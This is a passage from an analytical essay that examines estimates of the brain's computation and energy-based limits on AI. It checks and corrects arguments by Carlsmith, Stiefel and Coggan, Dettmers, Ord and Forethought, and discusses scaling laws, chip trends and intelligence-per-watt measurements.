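5. Therefore 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Measurement supports the first step, and the second follows from a law of physics, but Wolpert, the physicist whom Carlsmith interviewed for Open Philanthropy, thought that doing even this calculation rigorously would be a large research project. The third and fourth steps are premises about how brains compute, and no law of physics implies either.

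The physicist Jess Riedel gave Carlsmith a reason to accept the third step. Someone who sees a rock flying at them has to turn the light hitting their eyes into one decision, whether to dodge left or right, and so discards nearly all the information in that light. Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected most computing systems to erase about one bit per operation, because there is little to do with a single bit before discarding it. But Christiano pointed out that if evolution had access to reversible operations, brains might have used them from the start.

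Factoring shows that a limit on erasures does not logically imply a limit on FLOP. Given the product of two prime numbers, a computer can in principle find the primes without erasing anything, because each product comes from only one pair. The search can still take an enormous number of operations. Factoring one 240-digit number took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Brains don't seem to spend their time factoring, but a limit on erasures alone cannot rule out that they do something else that takes many operations and few erasures.

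A more convincing argument starts from the energy the brain uses. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the energy of Landauer's limit, though it passes on very little information. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do work worth one FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind stronger, but they compare the energy neurons use with a judgement about how much useful work a neuron does, and don't use Landauer's limit.

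Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, partly because several experts were confident of this and partly because his other methods mostly give lower numbers. But he does not regard this as a case of "a hard physical limit imposing a clean upper bound". His caution is justified, because the argument depends on its third and fourth steps as much as on the law.

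In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg applies Landauer's limit to the brain in two ways and gets very different results. He first supposes that each synapse does the work of a detailed neuron model, which requires 1.2 million FLOP/s. His estimate of the maximum rate at which a synapse could erase bits is only about seventeen times higher, so synapses look very efficient. (He uses too low a value for the limit at body temperature, and the correct one reduces seventeen to about seven.) He then uses a result from the mathematics of chaotic systems that a simple network of neurons loses about one bit per neuron per spike. For the whole brain this is about 10^11 bits per second, about eleven orders of magnitude from the limit. As in the dispute between Cannell and his critics, the answer depends on what the author counts as an operation.

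### What "the brain's FLOP/s" could mean

When Carlsmith began his research, he expected to find an agreed meaning for statements about how many FLOP/s the brain performs, but he came to think there isn't one. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes but is only one FLOP, so we could describe the same few minutes of thought as one FLOP or as trillions.

"The brain's FLOP/s" could mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Finding that number would require knowing the best possible algorithms, which we cannot learn by studying the brain. The phrase could instead mean the FLOP/s needed by a program that works the way the brain does, but then we have to specify how similar the program must be. Carlsmith imagines a program that divides its work between two halves, as the brain does, but uses the most efficient method available within each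 half. Neuroscience does not settle whether this program works like a brain.

AI forecasters might care most about how many FLOP/s the first human-built system to match people will use. This number may be much higher than the minimum possible, because the first design is unlikely to be the most efficient. It also depends on what engineers happen to discover.

Carlsmith suggests testing each definition on a computer whose FLOP/s we already know. For a V100 chip, a good definition should give about 10^14 FLOP/s. A definition based on imitating every transistor gives far too high a number, as his test in an earlier section showed. One based only on the chip's current task gives too low a number if the chip is poorly programmed. Carlsmith sees more promise in counting the FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that a perfect programmer could make the device perform. Applying this to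 a brain, though, would require deciding where programming it ends and rebuilding it begins.

His own estimate avoids most of these difficulties, because a computing budget can be large enough for the brain's tasks without being equivalent to the brain's own computation. Anyone trying to prove that a machine needs at least as much computation as a brain still faces them, because that proof requires a definite amount of computation for the brain and a reason why no machine could do the same tasks with less.

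### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan make that claim, and they call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence". With their preferred numbers, it reads

12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W.

From left to right, these are the power of one brain, the efficiency factor, the number of people and the margin.

The efficiency factor accounts for most of the result. If computers were as efficient as brains, the factor would be one, and the equation would give 290 billion watts, about a quarter of US generating capacity. The United States could power such a machine, even though it would need three times the thinking capacity of all humanity.

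#### Where the efficiency factor comes from

The factor comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to build a biologically realistic simulation of a mouse brain. Simulating ten million neurons took 270,000 watts. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain and get 2.7 billion watts. They compare this with the brain's 12 watts and state that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so they multiply by 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13.

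The division is wrong. Dividing 2.7 billion watts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the published figure. Correcting for speed raises the factor to about 7 × 10^12. Comparing energies gives nearly the same factor. According to the paper, one second of simulated thought takes 7.7 × 10^13 joules, 6.4 × 10^12 times the 12 joules a brain uses in a second.

With the correct factor, the equation gives 1.9 × 10^24 watts. In the paper's most optimistic case, where the machine only has to surpass one person, the result falls from about 800 times US generating capacity to about 200 times. The corrected equation still implies that superintelligence would need an impractical amount of power, but the correction matters in the optimistic case, as shown below.

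The correction also shows that the brain's efficiency does not affect the result. Stiefel and Coggan get the factor by dividing the simulation's power by a brain's power, and the equation then multiplies the factor by a brain's power, so the 12 watts cancel out. This leaves the power needed to simulate one brain at full speed, about 8 × 10^13 watts, multiplied by the number of people and the margin.

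That power depends heavily on the choice of computer. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Frontier, the supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan use for comparison elsewhere in their paper, performs fifteen times as many per joule. If a simulation could use Frontier's full speed, the power required in the one-person case would fall to about 14 times US generating capacity.

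#### How much detail to simulate

The power depends even more on how closely the simulation follows the biology. At the speeds the paper gives, the simulation performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of human brain activity, 400 million times Carlsmith's middle estimate. More detailed simulations would need much more computation. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Another estimate, which includes the random behaviour of single molecules, is 10^43 FLOP/s. The table shows how much power each would require on the Blue Brain machine.

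| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s | Power on the Blue Brain machine | Implied efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's tasks, in Carlsmith's middle estimate | 10^15 | 190,000 W | 15,000 |
| The brain's tasks, at the top of his mechanistic range | 10^17 | 19 million W | 1.5 million |
| The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain | 4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^13 W | 7 × 10^12 |
| The brain's molecules, in Markram's estimate | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^19 W | 6 × 10^18 |
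| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2 × 10^33 W | 1.5 × 10^32 |

The brain and the computer are the same in every row, so the change in the level of detail alone raises the supposed inefficiency of computers by 28 orders of magnitude. Stiefel and Coggan call their factor a lower bound because the Blue Brain simulation still leaves out a lot of biology, including some of the processing inside single cells. The factor would be a lower bound if a machine had to reproduce all of that biology to be intelligent, but the simulation cannot show that it must.

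The same method fails on a device we understand. Enthusiasts have simulated the 6502 chip transistor by transistor. In the attempt Carlsmith describes, a computer running at a billion cycles per second could run the simulated chip at only about a thousand cycles per second. The computer could do the chip's calculations far faster than the chip itself, and was slow only because it was simulating the transistors instead of doing the calculations directly. Yet by Stiefel and Coggan's reasoning, it needs a million cycles to do what the old chip does in one.

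### Must a machine do the same amount of computation?

Stiefel and Coggan answer this objection with their central premise, that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" whatever the machine's structure.

Landauer's limit creates a problem for the premise that a brain performs the same amount of computation as its simulation. A brain running on 12 watts can erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits per second, while the simulation performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of brain activity. If each of those FLOP corresponded to a step in the brain that erased even one bit, the brain would exceed the limit by a factor of 100. So the brain cannot be performing this much computation the way an ordinary computer does. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that one event in a neuron is equivalent to hundreds of FLOP. But that may mean only that neurons take a lot of computation to simulate. They also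 concede that FLOP may not be a suitable unit for nervous systems, and without a common unit, it is unclear what it means for a brain and a simulation to perform the same amount of computation.

Sandberg had already argued against the premise in 2016, in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer with the processing and storage of a human mind would need more than ten trillion watts, a trillion times what the brain uses. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg calculates that Krauss's figure implies at least 4 × 10^20 operations per second, well above most estimates for the brain. He remarks that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then working out the energy can give "any answer you want".

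Sandberg then gives several reasons why a machine might do a cognitive task with much less energy. A simplified neuron model can produce the main kinds of firing with about a hundredth of the computation that the most common detailed model requires. Hardware designed for one kind of calculation can save another one or two orders of magnitude. The largest savings come from doing the task at a different level. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in a moment, but a person can take an hour because people have to work through it with slow, general-purpose thought. He calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence".

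In a longer report with the same title, Sandberg (2016) concludes that the energy needs of an AI designed from scratch may be largely unrelated to those of a simulated brain. The AI's energy use might depend only on processing high-level ideas, instead of on billions of neurons firing.

Sorting is a favourable example, because brains faced little evolutionary pressure to do it well. The savings could be much smaller for tasks that brains evolved to do, such as recognising a face or walking over rough ground. Sandberg shows that the brain's computation is not a minimum for an artificial mind, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs one, though he does not show that such a mind will need few resources to run.

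Stiefel and Coggan reply that clever programs are "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable" and so not truly intelligent, and that success in a limited domain, such as chess, does not amount to human intelligence. A chess program is indeed not a mind, but each success still shows that one task people do with their brains can take far less computation than simulating a brain. The successes also extend well beyond games. The AI models that proved the lower bound on matrix multiplication run on conventional chips, and no power grid could have supplied the 8 × 10^13 watts that one simulated brain would need.

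Their other reply is that even if an approach without the biological detail were a thousand times more efficient, it would reduce the energy problem but not solve it. This is true if the machine has to match eight billion people, but not in their one-person case. Dividing the published figure of 9.7 × 10^14 watts by a thousand gives 9.7 × 10^11 watts, about 80% of US generating capacity. Correcting the mistake in the efficiency factor lowers this to 20%. With the thousandfold saving they allow for, the equation therefore no longer rules out a machine three times as capable as a person, and the table shows that the saving could be far greater.

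The estimate based on eight billion people also assumes that a superintelligent machine must match the computation of all human brains combined. Stiefel and Coggan point out that human achievements come from groups, which is a fair reason to require more than one person's intelligence. But multiplying by eight billion includes the computation people use for everyday activities, such as making breakfast and walking to work. Most people would consider a machine superintelligent if it outperformed the thousand best researchers in every field, and no one has calculated how many brains' worth of computation that would need.

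### The equation in 2026

Coggan and new co-authors have since used the equation to argue for research into energy-efficient AI. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) write that the equation "initially" showed that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They don't mention the mistaken division or recalculate the result.

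The new wording improves the argument in one respect. The original paper's conclusion was about superintelligence, whereas Chiel and colleagues describe the resources needed to mimic a brain, which is much closer to what the Blue Brain figures measure. They make this conditional on what we currently know about the brain's computations. They also accept that the "BioFlop", a proposed unit of biological computation that would allow a proper comparison with computers, may be hard to define precisely because brains are analogue.

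Their main recommendation, to study how the brain runs on so little power, makes sense without the equation. The brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer uses, which shows that the brain's abilities are possible at that power.

### Does running on any hardware waste energy?

A more general argument might still support Stiefel and Coggan's pessimism. An ordinary computer is medium-independent, meaning that the same program gives the same result on any suitable hardware. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who studies neuroscience, told Carlsmith that engineers achieve this by ignoring nearly everything that happens inside a transistor except whether its voltage is above or below a threshold, and by working hard to shield that voltage from disturbance. The brain instead exploits its own chemistry. When two proteins interact in a neuron, the interaction itself performs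 the computation, but a digital computer has to calculate it step by step. In the strong form of this argument, a medium-independent computer must always be less efficient than a device whose physics performs the computation directly.

There is good evidence that general-purpose hardware is less efficient than specialised hardware. Carlsmith cites an estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only four to eight in an analogue one, where the currents themselves represent the numbers. This saving of about 400 to 750 times is large, but far smaller than the factor of 7 × 10^12 in the equation. It also applies only when the analogue device is precise enough for the task, and Cannell stressed that precision requires additional resources. A brain has no such advantage for a task like sorting, which has nothing to do with protein chemistry.

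Some of the brain's energy savings come from its wiring rather than what it is made of. Chiel and colleagues note that the energy use of today's AI chips grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons, while the brain's grows in proportion to its neurons. The chips multiply dense grids of numbers, as if every neuron were connected to every other, which would mean 10^22 connections for 10^11 neurons. A neuron in the thinking parts of the brain receives signals from only about 10,000 others. At that rate, a whole brain would have about 10^15 connections, ten million times fewer. Engineers can copy this sparse wiring in silicon, and Intel's Loihi 2 chip already saves power because its artificial neurons communicate only when they fire.

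## Estimates taken from current AI systems

Researchers can count the operations an AI system performs, but for a brain they have to guess what counts as an operation. Many authors therefore take their numbers from AI systems. They base the requirement premise on the energy a system uses on a task, and the capability premise on curves that relate performance to training computation.

The resources that today's best method uses are enough for the task, but a better method may need less. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is about 860 joules, as much as a human brain uses in 43 seconds. Google also reported that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. The prompts may have changed somewhat over that year, but treating the earlier figure as a minimum would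 have been a large error.

Memory requirements can also change quickly. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* considers a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters fill the memory of 50 A100 chips. Training takes 200 chips because it requires three more numbers per parameter. The arithmetic is correct for two-byte parameters, but Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, describes a smaller model that gives high-quality output at 1.5 bits per parameter. In that format, a trillion parameters would fit on five A100s.

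### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

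L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word people write. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The part of the loss above E falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take roughly another hundred times as much computation.

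A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. We cannot infer from this alone whether the model has learned to prove theorems or run a company. That requires measuring how ability at each task varies with the loss, and the relationship may be steep or flat. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. But a model can also lower its loss by getting better at guessing surnames, which may not help with the task at all.

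Forecasters often reason from the abilities of earlier models instead of from loss. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considers whether power, chips and data would allow developers to keep scaling up training until the end of the decade. It suggests that this scaling could bring an advance as great as the one from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4, which solved sophisticated problems in 2023. The supply of power and chips limits how much computation developers can buy, but the expectation that this computation will produce another advance of that size rests on extrapolation from a few earlier models.

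### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, the machine-learning researcher quoted earlier, used trends like these to argue the opposite. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that hardware will stop improving before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do whatever people can.

In the passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, Dettmers starts from the premise that "computation is physical". A processor has to fetch data before it can calculate with them. A larger memory takes up more space, so on average its data are further away and take longer to arrive. This delay follows from physics, but how much data a task has to move depends on the program and the machine. Ordinary computers have to move a lot because they keep memory and processor apart.

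His next premise is that "If you want to get linear improvements, you need exponential resources", as quoted by a reader in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. Scaling laws partly support this, but they describe a trend in the results of present training methods. The premise also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. In the 100-step example, a tenfold cut in the error rate at each step raises the success rate from 37% to 90%, but the next tenfold cut adds only nine percentage points.

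Dettmers then argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, peaked in performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once, such as shorter number formats. He concludes from these premises that one or two years of scaling remain.

| Premise | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data takes time and energy | Physics and engineering | The layout of the machine and how much data the program moves |
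| Linear gains need exponential resources | Trend | Present training methods and the chosen measure of improvement |
| GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 | Engineering and trend | Prices, chip designs and which gains count as repeatable |
| One or two years of scaling remain | Forecast | All of the above, plus how much companies will spend |

#### Did chips peak in 2018?

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. It found that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while prices doubled about every five years and power consumption about every fifteen. These rates imply that performance per dollar doubled about every two years. However, in 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers, so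 part of the long-run trend may come from a jump just before Dettmers's date.

Comparing two chips from after that jump gives a better test. The V100 of 2017 performs about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers at 300 watts. The B200 of 2024 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 at 1,000 watts, so it is 18 times as fast and performs 5.4 times as many FLOP per joule. If prices rose at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, performance per dollar rose about sevenfold over those seven years. Chips therefore did not peak in 2018, though they improved more slowly than the long-run trend.

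A weaker version of the premise, that the easy gains are running out, has better support. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that number formats can keep getting shorter as they have so far. They also report that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every 3.3 years, far more slowly than computing speed. This supports Dettmers's concern about moving data. In the blog post *The Reticle Limit*, Anderson (2026), who once measured the masks used to print chips, estimates that hardware improved by only 47% between chip generations when the marketed gain was thirtyfold.

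#### The replies

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and the computing company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later in an essay that Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also thinks today's models lag behind what current hardware allows, because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet used the largest new clusters.

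Fu's figures allow for substantial but limited gains. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no real system achieves, would multiply useful computation by five. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might double it again, for a tenfold gain in total. By Hoffmann's formula, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the loss above E. Dettmers could accept all of this and still think that scaling is nearly over. New clusters would add more computation, but Fu and Dettmers would still have to agree on what a system can do with it.

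Other critics point out that Dettmers's conclusion is much broader than his premises. In *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), reader Dirk Bruere objects that GPUs may have reached their limits but that Dettmers ignores analogue hardware, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. A reader in the discussion on frontpage replies that companies can buy more GPUs and connect them with faster links. Neither reply shows that AGI will happen, but an argument that it never will must cover every kind of hardware and method. Dettmers's evidence concerns only GPUs and the programs that now run on them.

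According to the same discussion, Dettmers requires AGI to include physical work, and he expects the difficulty of gathering experience with robots to keep AI from meeting that requirement. A machine could therefore surpass people at all mental work without meeting his definition of AGI.

#### The forecast in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, a year after Dettmers's post, his forecast of one or two more years of scaling was still open, and the companies were still planning to expand. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that Anthropic's computers will draw about 3 billion watts at the end of 2026 and 10 billion at the end of 2027, up from more than 1 billion at the end of 2025. These figures are based partly on contracts and announcements, and the companies may miss them. But even 10 billion watts is less than 1% of US generating capacity, so money and construction times are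 likely to stop this growth well before the country runs out of electricity.

AI systems also became more capable during that year. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved the bounds on matrix multiplication and the permanent described earlier. Dettmers himself wrote in September 2026 that research projects that used to take a year now take weeks or even days with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He had asked one to find and work on a fresh problem in bioinformatics, a field he knows little about. In two hours on a machine in his laboratory, it established a new lower bound on heuristic methods and found faults in the data researchers use to evaluate work on the problem, but it did not match the best overall result.

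Software from Dettmers's laboratory can also run a model with 550 billion parameters on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves fewer than two bits per parameter. These achievements are compatible with what he wrote about chips, but they suggest that capability can rise quickly even if chips improve slowly. A slowdown in hardware is therefore not enough to support his forecast about AGI.

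In 2015 Dettmers based a pessimistic forecast on the brain. He estimated that it performs at least 10^21 operations per second, a rate that Carlsmith later considered very likely to be enough to match the brain's abilities. Dettmers concluded that supercomputers might reach this rate by 2037, but more realistically after 2080. The 2025 argument depends on the returns from today's training methods and the prices of today's chips, rather than on a figure for the brain.

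### Five years of the world's electricity

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) enough for one more major advance would take five years of the world's electricity. In the form of RL he discusses, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord published the calculation in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025 and in the paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that November.

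Ord starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and can use more computation by thinking longer. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for training is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL training would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. The next model, o3, fits the same pattern, with its score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

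To compare RL with pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, Ord uses the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each took about 100 times as much pre-training as the one before. Two earlier studies estimate that a hundredfold increase in training brings about the same gain as a thousandfold increase in thinking. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, matching one GPT step would take

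10^(2 × 3) = 10^6

times as much RL training.

Earlier gains from reinforcement learning (RL) required little extra computation because RL initially used so little. If RL adds 1% to the computation for training, using ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL accounts for half the total, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025.

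Grok 4's training used 200,000 GPUs. A millionfold increase would take 200 billion of them running for the same time. Ord gives only a final figure for the electricity needed, but it can be reproduced from round numbers. At 1,000 watts per GPU, including cooling, 200 billion GPUs draw 2 × 10^14 watts. The world generates about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average, so the GPUs would draw 57 times the world's output. Running them for a month would use nearly five years of the world's production.

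The calculation contains a small error. If RL is half of Grok 4's training, multiplying RL by a million multiplies the total by only 500,000, which would halve the electricity needed. The error does not affect Ord's conclusion, since two and a half years of the world's electricity is also far out of reach.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption that today's returns to RL training will persist. The following table keeps Ord's other numbers and changes only how many orders of magnitude of RL training match one order of magnitude of thinking.

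| Orders of RL training per order of thinking | Increase in RL training for one GPT step | Share of world electricity production |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as Ord finds | 1,000,000-fold | 5 years |
| 1.5 | About 32,000-fold | About 2 months |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | About 2 days |

Ord's ratio of two comes mainly from one company's models on one mathematics contest. He found that comparisons between o3 and GPT-5 on other tests would fit the same ratio, but only if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI had not disclosed whether it did. He also expects the straight lines on the charts to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. If so, returns may become worse than he assumes as scores approach 100%, although a harder test might then show a straight line again.

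In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI), Ord attributes RL's poor returns to how little information the model gets for the computation used. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens to solve an AIME problem. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, the model learns at most one bit from all of those tokens, whereas in pre-training it can learn something from every token. The inefficiency therefore comes partly from grading each attempt only once, and a method that also graded the intermediate steps could provide more information for the same computation.

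Forethought estimates that chips could also improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm. If all of that improvement went into energy efficiency, Ord's five years of electricity would fall to 18 days. That would still be an enormous amount for a single training run, so better chips alone would not be enough to sustain RL scaling.

Ord makes a strong case that developers cannot get another GPT-sized step by vastly scaling up the RL training they used in 2025. He allows that scaling it up ten or a hundred times could bring one or two more jumps, and he expects further gains from models that think for longer. But he also suggests that developers may be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. That suggestion assumes that no better training method will arrive, and the electricity calculation does not support this assumption.

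### Capability per joule

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures capability and energy together. The researchers tested more than twenty models that can run on personal computers or workstations, using about a million questions drawn from 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and two sets of exam questions. Answers to the problems and exams had to match reference answers. A reply to a chat prompt counted as a success if another AI system judged it at least as good as a much larger model's reply. The researchers recorded the AI chip's power draw every 50 milliseconds and defined intelligence per watt as accuracy divided by average power.

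| Year | Best local model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Dividing each year's success rate by its accuracy per watt gives an average power of about 290 watts in 2023 and 170 watts in 2025. So the gain came from about three times as many correct answers and a 40% reduction in power.

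Power is energy per second, so accuracy per watt does not account for how long a model takes to answer. A machine that took ten times as long at the same power would get the same score but use ten times the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold in 16 months. Better models account for a factor of about three and better hardware for about six, mainly because the newer chips answer faster.

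An eighteenfold increase in 16 months is a doubling roughly every four months. According to a study that Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite, performance per watt in computing doubled every 18 months from 1946 to 2009. The newer rate includes improvements in models as well as machines, so the two rates measure different things. It also comes from comparing the best pairings of models and chips available for local use, so it may not hold for the largest systems.

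Even for a fixed model, the energy per answer depends on how someone runs it. Answering 64 questions at a time in a data centre gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as answering them one at a time. Running the same models on a specialised SambaNova chip instead of the M4 Max gave about seven times as much. Each step to a shorter number format, down to four bits, cut energy by a factor of three or more. An author who quotes the energy per task without these conditions could be off by more than a factor of ten.

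Accuracy is also a poor measure of capability over long periods. A model that answers 71% of a test's questions can improve its accuracy by at most a factor of 1.4, however much more capable it becomes. Harder questions would leave more room for improvement, but they would also change the scale. An 80% score on a school mathematics contest does not correspond to any particular score on a test of running a laboratory.

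*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a more abstract measure, which has the same problem. It combines Landauer's limit with a definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and derives bounds on how much intelligence a machine can achieve with a given amount of power. To apply such a bound to a real machine, someone still has to choose which tasks count as intelligence.

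## Estimates taken from past progress

Physical limits apply to chips and power supplies. But how far AI could go also depends on better software, and no law of physics determines how good software can get. Forecasters usually measure how fast software has improved and extend the trend.

### Effective compute

Most of these estimates express the trend in effective compute, which treats a gain in efficiency as extra hardware. Suppose training a model to a certain level takes 10^24 FLOP, and a new method then reaches the same level with a quarter as much. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, because the old method would need that much to match the result.

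Nobody knows what the best possible program could do with a given chip, but researchers can measure how much less computation each year's programs need for the same result. If that amount has been falling threefold a year, a forecaster can assume that it will keep falling at that rate. The forecast then depends on how long the trend continues. The forecaster can also multiply software gains by hardware gains, or equivalently add their orders of magnitude. This is valid only if the software gain is the same for small and large models, and for every task that matters.

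### Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude

Forethought estimated how far AI could progress, measured in effective compute, once AI systems themselves design better software, design better chips and build more chips. It put the limit at about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth, and about 32 with the Sun's whole output.

Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase in the energy available to AI, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would add another nine.

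| Term | Orders of magnitude | Input from physics | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | None | An estimate for the brain, a guess about GPT-6 and a judgement about better methods |
| Chips | 6 | Landauer's limit | Erasures per FLOP and the efficiency of present chips |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | The sunlight that reaches the Earth | How much of it people could capture, and the share they would give to AI |
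| Energy from the whole Sun | 9 more | The Sun's output | Whether anyone could build the collectors |

Software contributes more than half of the 23, and it is the only term with no physical quantity in it. Forethought gets to 12 in four steps:

1. A person uses 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning.
2. Training GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP.
3. Each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, so GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn equally well.
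4. Better methods than the brain's could save another four to ten orders of magnitude.

The 5 orders of magnitude from the third step and the 4 to 10 from the fourth add up to between 9 and 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 12.

The lifetime figure matches Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, multiplied by a billion seconds (about 32 years). His mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. With that range, GPT-6 falls short of human efficiency by three to seven orders of magnitude instead of five.

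GPT-6 did not exist in March 2025, so Forethought assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and two more hundredfold steps give roughly 10^29 for GPT-6. GPT-5 broke this pattern five months later, probably using no more than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-6 needed only 10^27 FLOP to reach the same ability, the estimated room for improvement would be a hundred times smaller, even though the best possible software would be just as good.

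Forethought concedes that an operation in GPT-6 might be worth more or less than one in a brain, but assumes they are roughly equal. Everything beyond the brain's level depends on the last step, which comes from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They list ways a machine could learn more efficiently than people. For example, a brain gets little experience for its size, and people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study. Davidson and Houlden give each factor a range, such as 3 to 300 for better data. Multiplying the low ends gives four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives twelve. They cut the twelve to ten in case they had counted some gains twice.

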